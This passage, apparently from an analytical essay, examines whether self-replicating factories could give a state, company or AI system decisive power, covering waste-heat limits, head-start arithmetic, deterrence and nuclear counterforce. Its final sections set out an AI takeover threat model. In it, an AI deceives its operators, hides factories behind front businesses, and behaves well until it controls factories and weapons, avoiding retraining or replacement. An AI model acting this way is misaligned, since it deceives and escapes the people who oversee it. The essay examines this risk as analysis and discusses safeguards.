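Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. The planet's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so releasing 1,000 TW from nuclear or fossil fuel adds

1,000 TW / 510 trillion m² ≈ 2 watts per square metre.

Present energy use releases less than 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and 1,000 TW would release about 2. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre and, on central estimates, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. The heat from 1,000 TW would therefore cause roughly 1.5 °C of warming, on top of any greenhouse effect. Energy use would reach 1,000 TW after 5.8 doublings from its present level, and each further doubling would add twice as much heat as the one before. If the 1,000 TW were electricity from power stations that turn a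 third of their heat into power, generating and using it would release 3,000 TW of heat.

Solar panels use sunlight that would arrive anyway, rather than releasing stored energy. But as Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* explains, they absorb light that the ground would have reflected back into space. The extra heat depends on how reflective the ground is. Suppose a site gets an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, and panels reflect 10% of it. Pale sand might reflect 35%, so panels there add 50 watts of heat for every 40 watts of electricity. On dark soil that reflects 15%, they add only 10 watts. Solar power therefore has a clear advantage over thermal power stations, but panels add the most heat in the palest deserts.

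Published estimates of the limit mostly assume ordinary growth rates. UC San Diego describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year and waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. At that rate, energy use doubles about 13 times in 400 years. If it doubled every year, the same growth would take about 13 years.

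Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models the same process on Earth-like planets, up to the loss of liquid water. Hein and Rudelle (2020) project the historical link between energy use and GDP forward, and conclude that waste heat alone limits the size of the world economy even after carbon emissions stop.

That link could weaken if each unit of energy produced more value. However, *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) finds that historical productivity gains could support growth of only about 1.2% a year. Gains that small would make little difference to factories that doubled every year.

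Waste heat is the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around, according to the summary of 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Reflecting more sunlight from other parts of the Earth might offset some of the heat, but nobody has tried this on the necessary scale. The alternative is to move industry off the planet.

### The same ceiling at different speeds

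Faster machines don't raise any of these limits. They only reach them sooner.

| Doubling time | Time from 18 to 1,000 TW | Time from 18 to 6,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 1 month | 6 months | 8 months |
| 1 year | 6 years | 8 years |
| 2 years | 12 years | 17 years |
| 5 years | 29 years | 42 years |

Waste heat would limit the growth of nanotechnology too. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) considers tiny replicators that consume living matter, and assumes that they use about 100 MJ for each kilogram they process. At that rate, machines of any size that release 1,000 TW of heat can make about 315 billion tons of material a year. They would need three and a half years to duplicate the world's 1.1 trillion tons of buildings, roads and machines. Near the heat limit, replicators that could copy themselves in 1,000 seconds would have to sit idle most of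 the time to avoid releasing too much heat.

Conventional factories that double every year could therefore grow about as large as nanotechnological ones within a decade, if they started from today's world economy. Even five doublings would multiply world industry 32-fold. But everyone shares the same land and atmosphere, so the slower factories could grow this large only if nobody with faster machines used up the room first.

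## When growth widens the gap between rivals

Exponential growth does not by itself pull two rivals apart, as the comparison of American and British output illustrated. If countries A and B have outputs A(t) and B(t) after t years, the ratio between them is

A(t) / B(t) = (A₀ / B₀) × e^((a − b)t),

where a and b are the two growth rates. If they are equal, the ratio never changes. To increase it, A has to start earlier, grow at a faster rate, or grow in a way that speeds up with size.

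### What a head start is worth

If two equal rivals both double every T years and one starts L years before the other, the leader gets L/T extra doublings. It is then

2^(L/T)

times as large as its rival for as long as both keep growing.

| Head start | Doubling every month | Every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64 times | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
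| 1 year | 4,096 times | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 17 million times | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |

Only the owner of a tiny seed could benefit fully from 24 monthly doublings, because anyone who started larger would run out of room first. Fast machines still make a short lead far more valuable. Becoming ten times larger than a rival takes a head start of 3.3 doubling times, which is 14 weeks for machines that double monthly and more than three years for machines that double yearly. A government might hide a project for 14 weeks, but it could hardly hide three years of new mines, steelworks and solar fields.

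Binder points out that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the rival's production. That is true once both countries are growing at full speed, but an existing economy takes several years to get there. In his model of the transition, energy output first doubles after about four years and doubles again two years later. A country that started two years before an equal rival would therefore produce less than twice the rival's energy after its own first doubling, and only twice as much after its second.

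A head start also loses its value when the leader runs out of room. Suppose two rival countries both double their factories yearly, and each has room for six doublings on its own territory. If one starts two years earlier, it is four times as large as the other from year two to year six. It then stops growing, and the other catches up by year eight.

### If everyone else stands still

The leader's share of world output rises fastest if nobody else grows at all. After n doublings, an actor that began with a share s has a share of

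s × 2ⁿ / (s × 2ⁿ + 1 − s).

At one doubling a year, this gives the following times.

| Starting share of world output | Time to reach 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (roughly the United States) | 1.6 years | 4.8 years | 8.2 years |
| 5% | 4.2 years | 7.4 years | 10.9 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 9.8 years | 13.3 years |

A country that began with a quarter of world output would have to grow almost 300-fold to reach 99%. World output would then be about 75 times today's, which takes 6.2 doublings and would use up nearly all the room on Earth. The country would have to stop sooner if it built only on its own territory. The United States, for example, could increase its energy supply twelvefold by covering a tenth of its land with solar film. If output rose in step with energy, that would give it 80% of world output.

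Rivals are unlikely to wait that long. Binder argues that if the United States gave up automated factories and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Each year, other countries would face the same temptation to build them. If they all started growing just as fast after one year, the leader's share would settle at 40%, or at 57% if they started after two.

### Investing more than a rival

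A country that reinvests more of its output also pulls ahead, as in Binder's example of two equal rivals. If an economy doubles every ten months when it reinvests everything and every 20 months when it reinvests half, the ratio of the faster-growing economy's size to the slower one's doubles every 20 months.

Pulling ahead by growing faster uses up a lot of room. A country that grows twice as fast as its rival has to grow a hundredfold to become ten times larger relative to it, because the rival grows tenfold in the meantime. This would take five and a half years and more than six doublings. Smaller differences in growth rate widen the gap much more slowly. A country that reinvested 50% would need five doublings, which would take more than eight years, to double its size relative to one that reinvested 40%.

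A high savings rate may also allow fast growth to begin sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that an economy can grow by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output it saves and c is the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job. A country that saves 20% needs this cost to fall to about $15,000. One that saves 40% can pay about $40,000, so it could start while the technology was still too expensive for its rival.

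These differences may favour authoritarian governments, which can hold back consumption more easily. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether such governments could lose the race to advanced AI and still achieve industrial dominance. Such governments would need AI good enough to run the factories, but it would not have to be the best in the world.

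### How practice speeds up growth

So far each country has grown at a constant rate. In practice, manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Economists describe this with a learning curve, which gives the fall in cost for each doubling of total production. If the cost of making machines halves, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

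Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of this effect for Forethought's note on the industrial explosion.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer and other hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Economy as a whole | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |

One analysis concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The estimate for robots themselves is among the least reliable, because the investment firm behind it did not provide its raw data.

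If the growth rate doubles after every b doublings of the stock, each doubling takes 2^(−1/b) times as long as the one before. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that one country starts a year before an otherwise identical rival. The last column shows how much larger the leader's stock would be than the rival's when the leader completes its eighth doubling.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for eight doublings | Length of the eighth | Value of a one-year head start |
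|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 years | 12 months | 2 times |
| 5 | 5.2 years | 4.5 months | 5 times |
| 3 | 4.1 years | 2.4 months | 12 times |
| 1 | 2 years | 3 days | 130 times |

Learning could therefore make a modest head start much more valuable, even for conventional machines. The bottom row is not believable, because nobody could build steelworks and power lines in three days. Construction delays weaken the effect in the other rows too, because they reduce the benefit of better machines. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that some kinds of capital may improve more slowly than robots and hold back everything else.

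The table also assumes that each country learns only from its own factories. If the rival can buy or copy the leader's improved machines, it starts from the better design and skips the slow early doublings.

### When the larger economy grows faster

In Forethought's note on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson uses a simple model in which growth speeds up with size. A larger economy can build more AI researchers and learn from more production, so its growth rate rises in proportion to its output Y:

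dY/dt = kY².

If output starts at Y₀, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The formula gives infinite output at t = 1/(kY₀), so it can describe only a limited period. Suppose A starts twice as large as B, and they neither trade nor share technology.

| Growth of A | Growth of B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none yet | 2 times |
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 3 times |
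| 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 5 times |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 11 times |

When a rival follows the same accelerating growth curve as the leader, but later, the leader's relative advantage grows. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as both speed up. Once both economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

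This argument requires economies that eventually double every couple of years, which conventional factories could achieve without nanotechnology on most of Binder's estimates. But it also requires growth to accelerate, and Binder's basic calculation, which assumes unchanging technology, gives a constant rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out when acceleration would occur. They write output as Y = A × K^β, where K is the stock of machines, including those that replace workers, and A is the level of technology. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find, so doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by only 2^ρ. Growth accelerates if

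ρ + β > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate ρ at 0.32 for the US economy. Growth therefore accelerates if β is above 0.68, meaning that doubling the number of machines raises output by at least 60%. This seems likely during the first few doublings, when an owner can build more factories to the same plans, but less likely as good land and ore run short. The estimate of ρ comes from work by Bloom and colleagues, as does the figure of three doublings for the whole economy in the table of learning curves, so neither figure is independent evidence for the other. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

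### Why the leader needs half the world

Davidson's model of isolated economies leaves out trade. Countries that trade can use one another's machines and discoveries, so their growth depends on the size of the whole bloc. If the United States, with 25% of world output, cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

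Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would go from 25% to about 72%, and the same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries. It is more helpful to calculate how long a head start the leader would need. If US output doubled every year while everyone else's stayed constant, the United States would pass half of world output after 1.6 years.

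An alliance could start with a slim majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half if Britain alone left.

Even a bloc with a majority of output would depend on outsiders for some products. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The bloc would keep its majority, and if output doubled every week, it would recover in eleven days. He argues that a few weeks of slower growth might seem a small sacrifice for economic dominance. The sacrifice would be much greater with conventional factories, which would take 1.6 years to recover at one doubling a year.

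The two sides' losses might also be unequal. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output lost access to ASML's machines and its output fell to a third of its previous level, while everyone else's fell by half. The two sides would then produce the same amount. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, with the leader replacing foreign suppliers one at a time. The leader could also use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

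Another objection is that the winning bloc could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to their partners. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that they might accept the risk, share an ideology that held them together, or use AI to make binding promises. Davidson adds that if the leader is a single country, its government can stop one half from leaving the other behind. This last reply is convincing for a country, but it doesn't apply to an alliance, which has no such government.

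### Whether the leader can prevent copying

Davidson worries most about the objection that rivals can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each improvement, but followers can buy an example and take it apart. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques.

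Companies in the leading country would also want to sell their technology. A company that exports robots gets paid for them, but the buyer's country also learns how to make them. The company has no reason to count that against the sale, so a government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban sales that made its own citizens richer, and keep the ban in place for years. According to Binder, the US government did put export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities, days after the model's release, but only briefly.

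Davidson expects much of the new machinery to be outside the United States, where most of the world's factories and workers are. AI is worth more to a company that can combine it with both, so an American AI system might direct German workers in German factories to build robots. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German owners might also keep most of the profit.

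He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to outgrow the world.

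### Ordinary machines and exotic ones

Conventional factories may be easier to copy than the technology Davidson has in mind. International relations scholars have often assumed that latecomers catch up cheaply by using others' inventions. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has become less true as weapons have grown more complex. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has struggled to match American fighter jets, even though information now travels much more easily.

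The furnaces, lathes and motors in a self-replicating factory are familiar, and any industrial country has engineers who understand them. But making thousands of machines work together without people is an integration problem, like building a modern jet, and much of the necessary knowledge would be in software.

But flaws in a copy matter far less for a factory than for a fighter jet. A jet that is slightly slower or easier to detect may lose every battle, whereas a factory that takes 20% longer to copy itself still grows exponentially. If the original doubles every year, the inferior version falls behind by a factor of two after six years. Conservative designs are even easier to copy because they have wide margins.

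Nanotechnology would probably be harder to reverse-engineer, because few people would understand how to make the first machine. But it might be easier to steal than a 100-ton seed, which is too large to smuggle out. A spy who smuggled out one working replicator and its instructions might have everything needed to make more.

With conventional factories, the leader's best chance of staying ahead may be to deny rivals a few essential inputs. Advanced chips are the obvious choice, since rivals can understand how ASML's chipmaking machines work and still need years to build their own. This gives the leader more time only if it controls the supply, because a leader that depends on the same foreign company could be cut off too.

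### A smaller leader with a longer lead

Some readers of Davidson's essay think he overestimates how easily rivals could copy a leader's technology. In their view, a country whose AI was far ahead would keep replacing its machines with better ones before foreign engineers could reverse-engineer the old ones. It would also lose fewer secrets to spies, because AI systems would do the research and few people would know the details. Even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

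Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Leaks and spying would not speed up as much, because they depend on people. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States. If factories doubled yearly, a four-year lead would mean having 16 times as many.

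Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this reasoning. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares rival projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If wind provides 90% of both cars' acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks a great deal. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use. If the leader makes only a small part of the world's discoveries, its lead in years will therefore shrink as progress speeds up.

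Factories would probably leak more technology to rivals than AI laboratories do. Kokotajlo notes that whole economies leak much more than AI projects. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but failed because spies and entrepreneurs carried plans and expertise abroad.

Much of this dispute depends on how fast the factories replicate. If a country had a six-month lead during which its rivals stood still, it would have to double its output every six weeks to get from 5% of world output to half. Starting from 25%, it would have to double its output in less than four months, which is slightly faster than the top of Binder's range for existing technology. With conventional factories, a small country would need a lead of several years. Davidson replies to his critics that rivals would by then have good AI of their own, or could buy it, and would have time to copy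 the machines.

By the same arithmetic, a single company would find it hard to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of machinery and a temporary monopoly on the best AI, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the monopoly lasted nine months after the company acquired the machinery, the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else in that time. At one doubling a year, it would need to hold off competitors and its own government for almost nine years. Davidson has since become somewhat more optimistic about the company's chances, because it might have better AI and more time to improve its robots than he first assumed.

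### Resources nobody owns yet

On Earth, a leader eventually stops growing and its rivals catch up. The leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim resources that others would need later. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest unclaimed resource is the rest of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so growth in space could continue for about 30 more doublings.

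Suppose two otherwise equal countries double in size every year, one has a two-year head start, and they divide the solar system in proportion to their size when they reach it. The leader gets 80%, or 59% if its head start is only six months. The division makes the lead permanent without increasing it. *How to make the future better* gives this as a reason to settle the rules for space early, since a single country or company could otherwise turn a brief technological advantage into lasting material superiority.

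The lead would also grow if the first to arrive could take more than a proportional share. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* examines this possibility for a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Robots would mine asteroids, turn the material into collectors, and use the power to mine more. In the essay's example, the area of collectors grows about 80-fold in four years, doubling every seven and a half months. If the first owner had invested $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up.

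A large state could easily raise $40 billion, but building and launching that many collectors at once would be harder. The owner of the inner orbits could also put collectors between the Sun and a rival's swarm, so late arrivals might get less sunlight as well as less material.

Anyone gaining such a lead would probably be noticed. The essay suggests that the first owner could pass the project off as ordinary asteroid mining, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and only for a short time. One commenter replied that much of the technology doesn't exist yet, and that developing it quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme. Another argued that rivals able to build such a swarm would be unlikely to wait a year to start, because they would all know how much difference a year would make.

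A leader could also try to keep others from reaching space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether someone might fill the space around the Earth with debris after getting their own equipment out. The follow-up, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, finds this less promising. Rockets carry little shielding today because collisions are rare, and better shielding would protect them but add a large, though manageable, amount of weight. More effective ways to block launches may exist, since armed forces have very likely considered how to stop missiles while they are still climbing.

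## Whether greater output amounts to decisive power

In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and for the next four years no other country had nuclear weapons. Even so, the Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe. Self-replicating factories could give their owner an even larger share of world output, but the owner would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could also make everyone else obey.

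### From factories to weapons

Binder expects a fully automated economy to make more shells, drones and other weapons than any rival could. Machines would run the arms factories and the army would need fewer soldiers, so even a country with a small population could field a huge arsenal if it had the raw materials. The United States now spends about 3% of its output on its armed forces. If output doubled five times and that share stayed the same, its military budget would be nearly as large as the whole American economy is today.

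The Second World War is the strongest evidence that output wins wars. In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 163,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan built about 68,000. High output also lets a country survive enormous losses. The Soviet Union lost about 20,000 tanks in the second half of 1941, then built about 24,000 in 1942. Germany built only about 9,000 that year, although its economy was by then larger. The share of its industry that a country devotes to weapons can therefore matter as much as the industry's size.

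In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why numbers can count for so much. Suppose two forces have A and B weapons of equal quality, and every weapon can fire at any enemy. If they fight until the smaller force, B, is gone, the larger one has

√(A² − B²)

weapons left. With 400 weapons against 100, the larger force loses only 13. At one doubling a year, a two-year head start would give that ratio. The smaller side's weapons would have to be 16 times as effective to make the fight even. Real battles often fit the formula poorly, because terrain, range and surprise keep many weapons from firing at once.

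### Larger economies that lost

The United States dropped about 7 million tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, roughly twice what the Allies dropped in the Second World War, but North Vietnam still won. The American economy was about a thousand times larger than Afghanistan's, and the United States spent around $2 trillion over 20 years on the war there, but the Taliban then retook the country within weeks.

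In both wars the richer side could have gone on fighting but decided that winning wasn't worth it, partly because its soldiers were dying. An automated state with robot soldiers would not have that reason to stop, so these defeats are weaker evidence that it would lose. But the United States also failed to set up local governments that could last without its support, and more firepower would not have solved that problem.

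An automated state might try to occupy other countries permanently instead. A common rule of thumb is that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, occupying every country except the United States would take about 160 million soldiers. Binder's model of the transition reaches hundreds of millions of robots after eight years, so a force of that size is conceivable. But most of those robots would be working in factories, and nobody has shown that a robot can police a city.

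Davidson and MacAskill discuss another route, in which a country with an economy twice as large as its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology and therefore militarily dominant. Technology can decide a war. In 1991 an American-led coalition needed only six weeks to defeat Iraq, whose weapons were about a generation behind. But a larger economy implies a 30-year lead only if economies grow mainly by inventing things. Factories that copy existing machines can double a country's output without giving it a technological lead.

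### Dependence on the leader's goods

A leader that supplied most of the world's goods could threaten to cut off anyone who disobeyed. Such threats have sometimes won concessions. In 2025 China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, restricted their export, and the United States lowered some tariffs in a deal to ease the restrictions. Threats to cut off supply have been less effective when the buyer cared more about the dispute. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, yet European countries armed Ukraine after Russia's invasion and cut that share to about 19% by 2024.

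Countries that had let most of their own industry close would be easier to coerce. But the leader's customers could also use self-replicating factories. A country that could make a tenth of what it needed would be able to make all of it in a little over three years if its output doubled every year. To keep others dependent, the leader would have to sell only finished goods, not machines that can make more machines.

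### Large targets that take years to build

Nobody could hide an industrial build-up on this scale. Doubling the American energy supply with Binder's plastic solar film would mean covering about 78,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Scotland, and the new mines and steelworks would also be visible from satellites. At one doubling a year, rivals would have years to impose sanctions, sabotage the factories or attack them.

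Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a similar argument about AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to build it alone. This threat could deter states from racing, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that under most projections, rivals would have months to years to act. Both points apply even more strongly to factories, which take up far more land and grow more slowly.

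Whether rivals would use the time is much less certain. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers an American superintelligence project and divides the argument into three claims:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the project succeeds (70% likely);
- if so, it delays the project by at least six months, by means that could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes (60%);
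- the United States then backs down (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%.

The odds could well be lower for factories. Delaney notes that a country can expand AI computing gradually, so that no single step seems worth a war. A new steelworks is even less provocative. China's share of world manufacturing rose from about 6% in 2000 to nearly 30% in the early 2020s. Other countries eventually responded with tariffs and export controls, but did not attack Chinese factories. A country whose output doubled every year would cause far more alarm, especially if it was building weapons.

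Countries have attacked industrial sites when they were frightened enough. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but such weapons don't always prevent attacks. Ukraine has repeatedly hit oil refineries deep inside Russia, and Russia hasn't used nuclear weapons in response.

Attacks might not do lasting damage. Despite heavy Allied bombing, German aircraft production more than doubled between 1942 and 1944. The Allies did better when they concentrated on fuel. According to the official American survey of the bombing, output from Germany's synthetic fuel plants fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September 1944. A modern attacker would probably look for a similar weak point, such as chip plants or the large transformers that already take years to replace.

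A self-replicating factory system can rebuild itself after an attack. If it doubles every year, destroying half of it sets it back by a year and destroying 90% sets it back by 3.3 years, provided that the attack leaves a balanced set of machines. To prevent further growth, a rival would have to destroy half the machinery every year, which would mean a long war in which the owner could strike back.

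Rivals also have less dangerous options. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. A country that feared a rival's factories could likewise disperse its own industry and protect its weapons. Slow growth makes this easier, because a few years is enough time to dig tunnels and build missiles.

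### Whether mass production could defeat nuclear weapons

A country can deter an attack with a smaller nuclear arsenal than its enemy's, as long as enough warheads would survive the attack to destroy the enemy's cities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy experts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argue that this limits what economic power can achieve. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over matters that Russian leaders consider vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Nearly half the world's people live in the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. Several other countries could probably build them within a few years if they felt threatened.

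To escape this limit, the leader would have to destroy almost all of a rival's weapons at once, stop the rival from giving launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Mass production is most obviously useful for shooting down missiles. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, reports that the United States has only 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If every shot is independent, the chance that a warhead gets past n interceptors is

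0.45ⁿ.

Russia has roughly 1,700 long-range warheads deployed. With ten interceptors for each, or 17,000 in total, an average of 0.6 warheads would get through. If each warhead travelled with nine indistinguishable decoys, the defender would need 170,000 interceptors. An economy several times larger than today's could probably make that many, given that American factories made more than 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War.

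The weakest assumption in this calculation is that shots are independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next nine, so building more of the same interceptor won't help.

Cost has been another obstacle to missile defense. In an example from *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to outspend the attacker ten to one. If two equal economies double every year and devote the same share of output to this contest, the leader needs a head start of 3.3 years to afford this. Pimpale expects AI to make interception much cheaper by automating design and engineering, even without better robots. If an interceptor cost $100,000, the leader could win with a tenth of its rival's spending.

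But the American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's, so by the same arithmetic the United States should be able to afford a defence against Russian missiles today. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Cost is only part of the problem, because attackers can also use cheap decoys and fire from unexpected directions. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a city.

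Submarines make a disarming attack harder still. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every submarine. Pimpale proposes large fleets of radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. Winter-Levy replies that the number of drones needed would be enormous, that seawater blocks most signals, and that the defender could jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Factories that double every year could supply the drones, but greater output wouldn't stop seawater from blocking signals.

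Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming attack. Rivals would see much of the preparation, since the plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They could build more missiles, keep more submarines at sea, or attack before the system was ready. Pimpale suggests that the leading country could disguise some weapons, for example as a data centre in space, but accepts that spies might expose the scheme.

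*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a world economy that makes a thousand times more warheads. Even a much smaller increase would make a shield harder to build, if the lagging country could afford it. An article in Lawfare argues more generally that new weapons have given only temporary advantages, because other countries soon copied them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, however, that nuclear weapons protect a lagging country only for a time, and that a country without a comparable AI industry will eventually lose the ability to retaliate.

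All of this suggests that a leader with four times its rival's industry probably still could not disarm a major nuclear power. A leader with a hundred times as much might manage it after years of work, but it would have to stay ahead that long without provoking an attack.

### A state, a company or an AI system

A state is best placed to use the factories this way because it already has territory and armed forces and can approve its own projects. If it has nuclear weapons, it can also threaten anyone who attacks its factories.

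A government with self-replicating factories might gain power over its own people well before it gains power over other countries. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped to keep rulers accountable. Rulers who rely on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. A government that already controls the police and army doesn't have to outgrow the rest of the world to gain this power at home.

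A company has to obey the state it operates in. Davidson's essay for Forethought notes that a government would have strong security reasons to intervene, because the company's industry could make weapons. The company could lobby, fight in court and try to make the government depend on its services. These tactics might delay intervention by a year or two, far less than the almost nine years the company would need at one doubling a year. The East India Company once ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, but the British government took over both in 1858. A company would have a better chance if it captured the government instead of resisting it, and its power would then be that of a state.

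An AI system acting against its operators would start with much less. It would need land, electricity, machines and computers that its operators couldn't switch off. Suppose it secretly acquired a 100-ton seed that used one megawatt, which is within the range of the NASA team's estimates. The table shows what would happen if the seed doubled every year and ran on solar film.

| Years | Machinery | Share of the world's manufacturing machinery | Area of solar film |
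|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 tons | 0.0002% | 0.8 km² |
| 10 | 100,000 tons | 0.005% | 26 km² |
| 15 | 3.3 million tons | 0.2% | 820 km² |
| 20 | 105 million tons | 5% | 26,000 km² |

After ten years the site would be as large as a town and use a gigawatt of power. Factories that replicate slowly are easy to notice long before they become powerful.

The AI would do better to pass the factories off as an ordinary business than to hide them. It could set up companies, spread the machines over many sites, buy electricity from the grid and hire lawyers and builders who believed the business was normal. With enough money, it could also buy existing plants and skip the early doublings. But it would have to keep up the deception for years, and any bank, inspector, supplier or employee might start asking questions. Its operators might also retrain or replace it in that time. An AI that could do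 its damage in a few weeks would need to deceive far fewer people.

The AI might not need to build anything secretly, because people may build the factories and put AI in charge of them. According to Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that people may gradually hand control to AI systems. Competing governments would have good reason to automate factories and then weapons, since a government that kept people in charge would be slower than its rivals. An AI that wanted power could behave well until it ran most of the factories and weapons. The slow years of growth would then happen openly, with human money and legal approval.

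This reply removes most of the protection that slow growth offers against a rogue AI, so for this kind of takeover the factories' doubling time matters less than who can still switch them off. Some protection would remain, because the AI would have to behave well for years, through inspections and upgrades, and a successor with different aims might replace it before it could act. Operators could also use several unrelated AI systems and keep power supplies and weapons under separate human control, but years of good behaviour could persuade them that such precautions were a waste of money.

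### What nanotechnology was supposed to add

Nanotechnology was supposed to let its owner start with almost nothing, work in secret and finish before anyone could respond. Conventional factories offer none of these advantages to someone who starts with a small seed. A large state can make up for slow doubling by starting with existing industry, but it can't hide the result.

Even molecular machines would be hard to hide if they made large amounts of material. At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, a workshop making a ton of products a day would use about 1.2 megawatts. An ordinary industrial building could draw that much without attracting attention, but production on the scale of world industry would be as visible as any other production of that size. A secret workshop would therefore be decisive only if a few hundred tons of its products were enough, for example tiny devices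 that could disable a rival's missiles before launch. Delaney considers a similar scheme using miniature drones and thinks it would probably leave dozens of warheads working.

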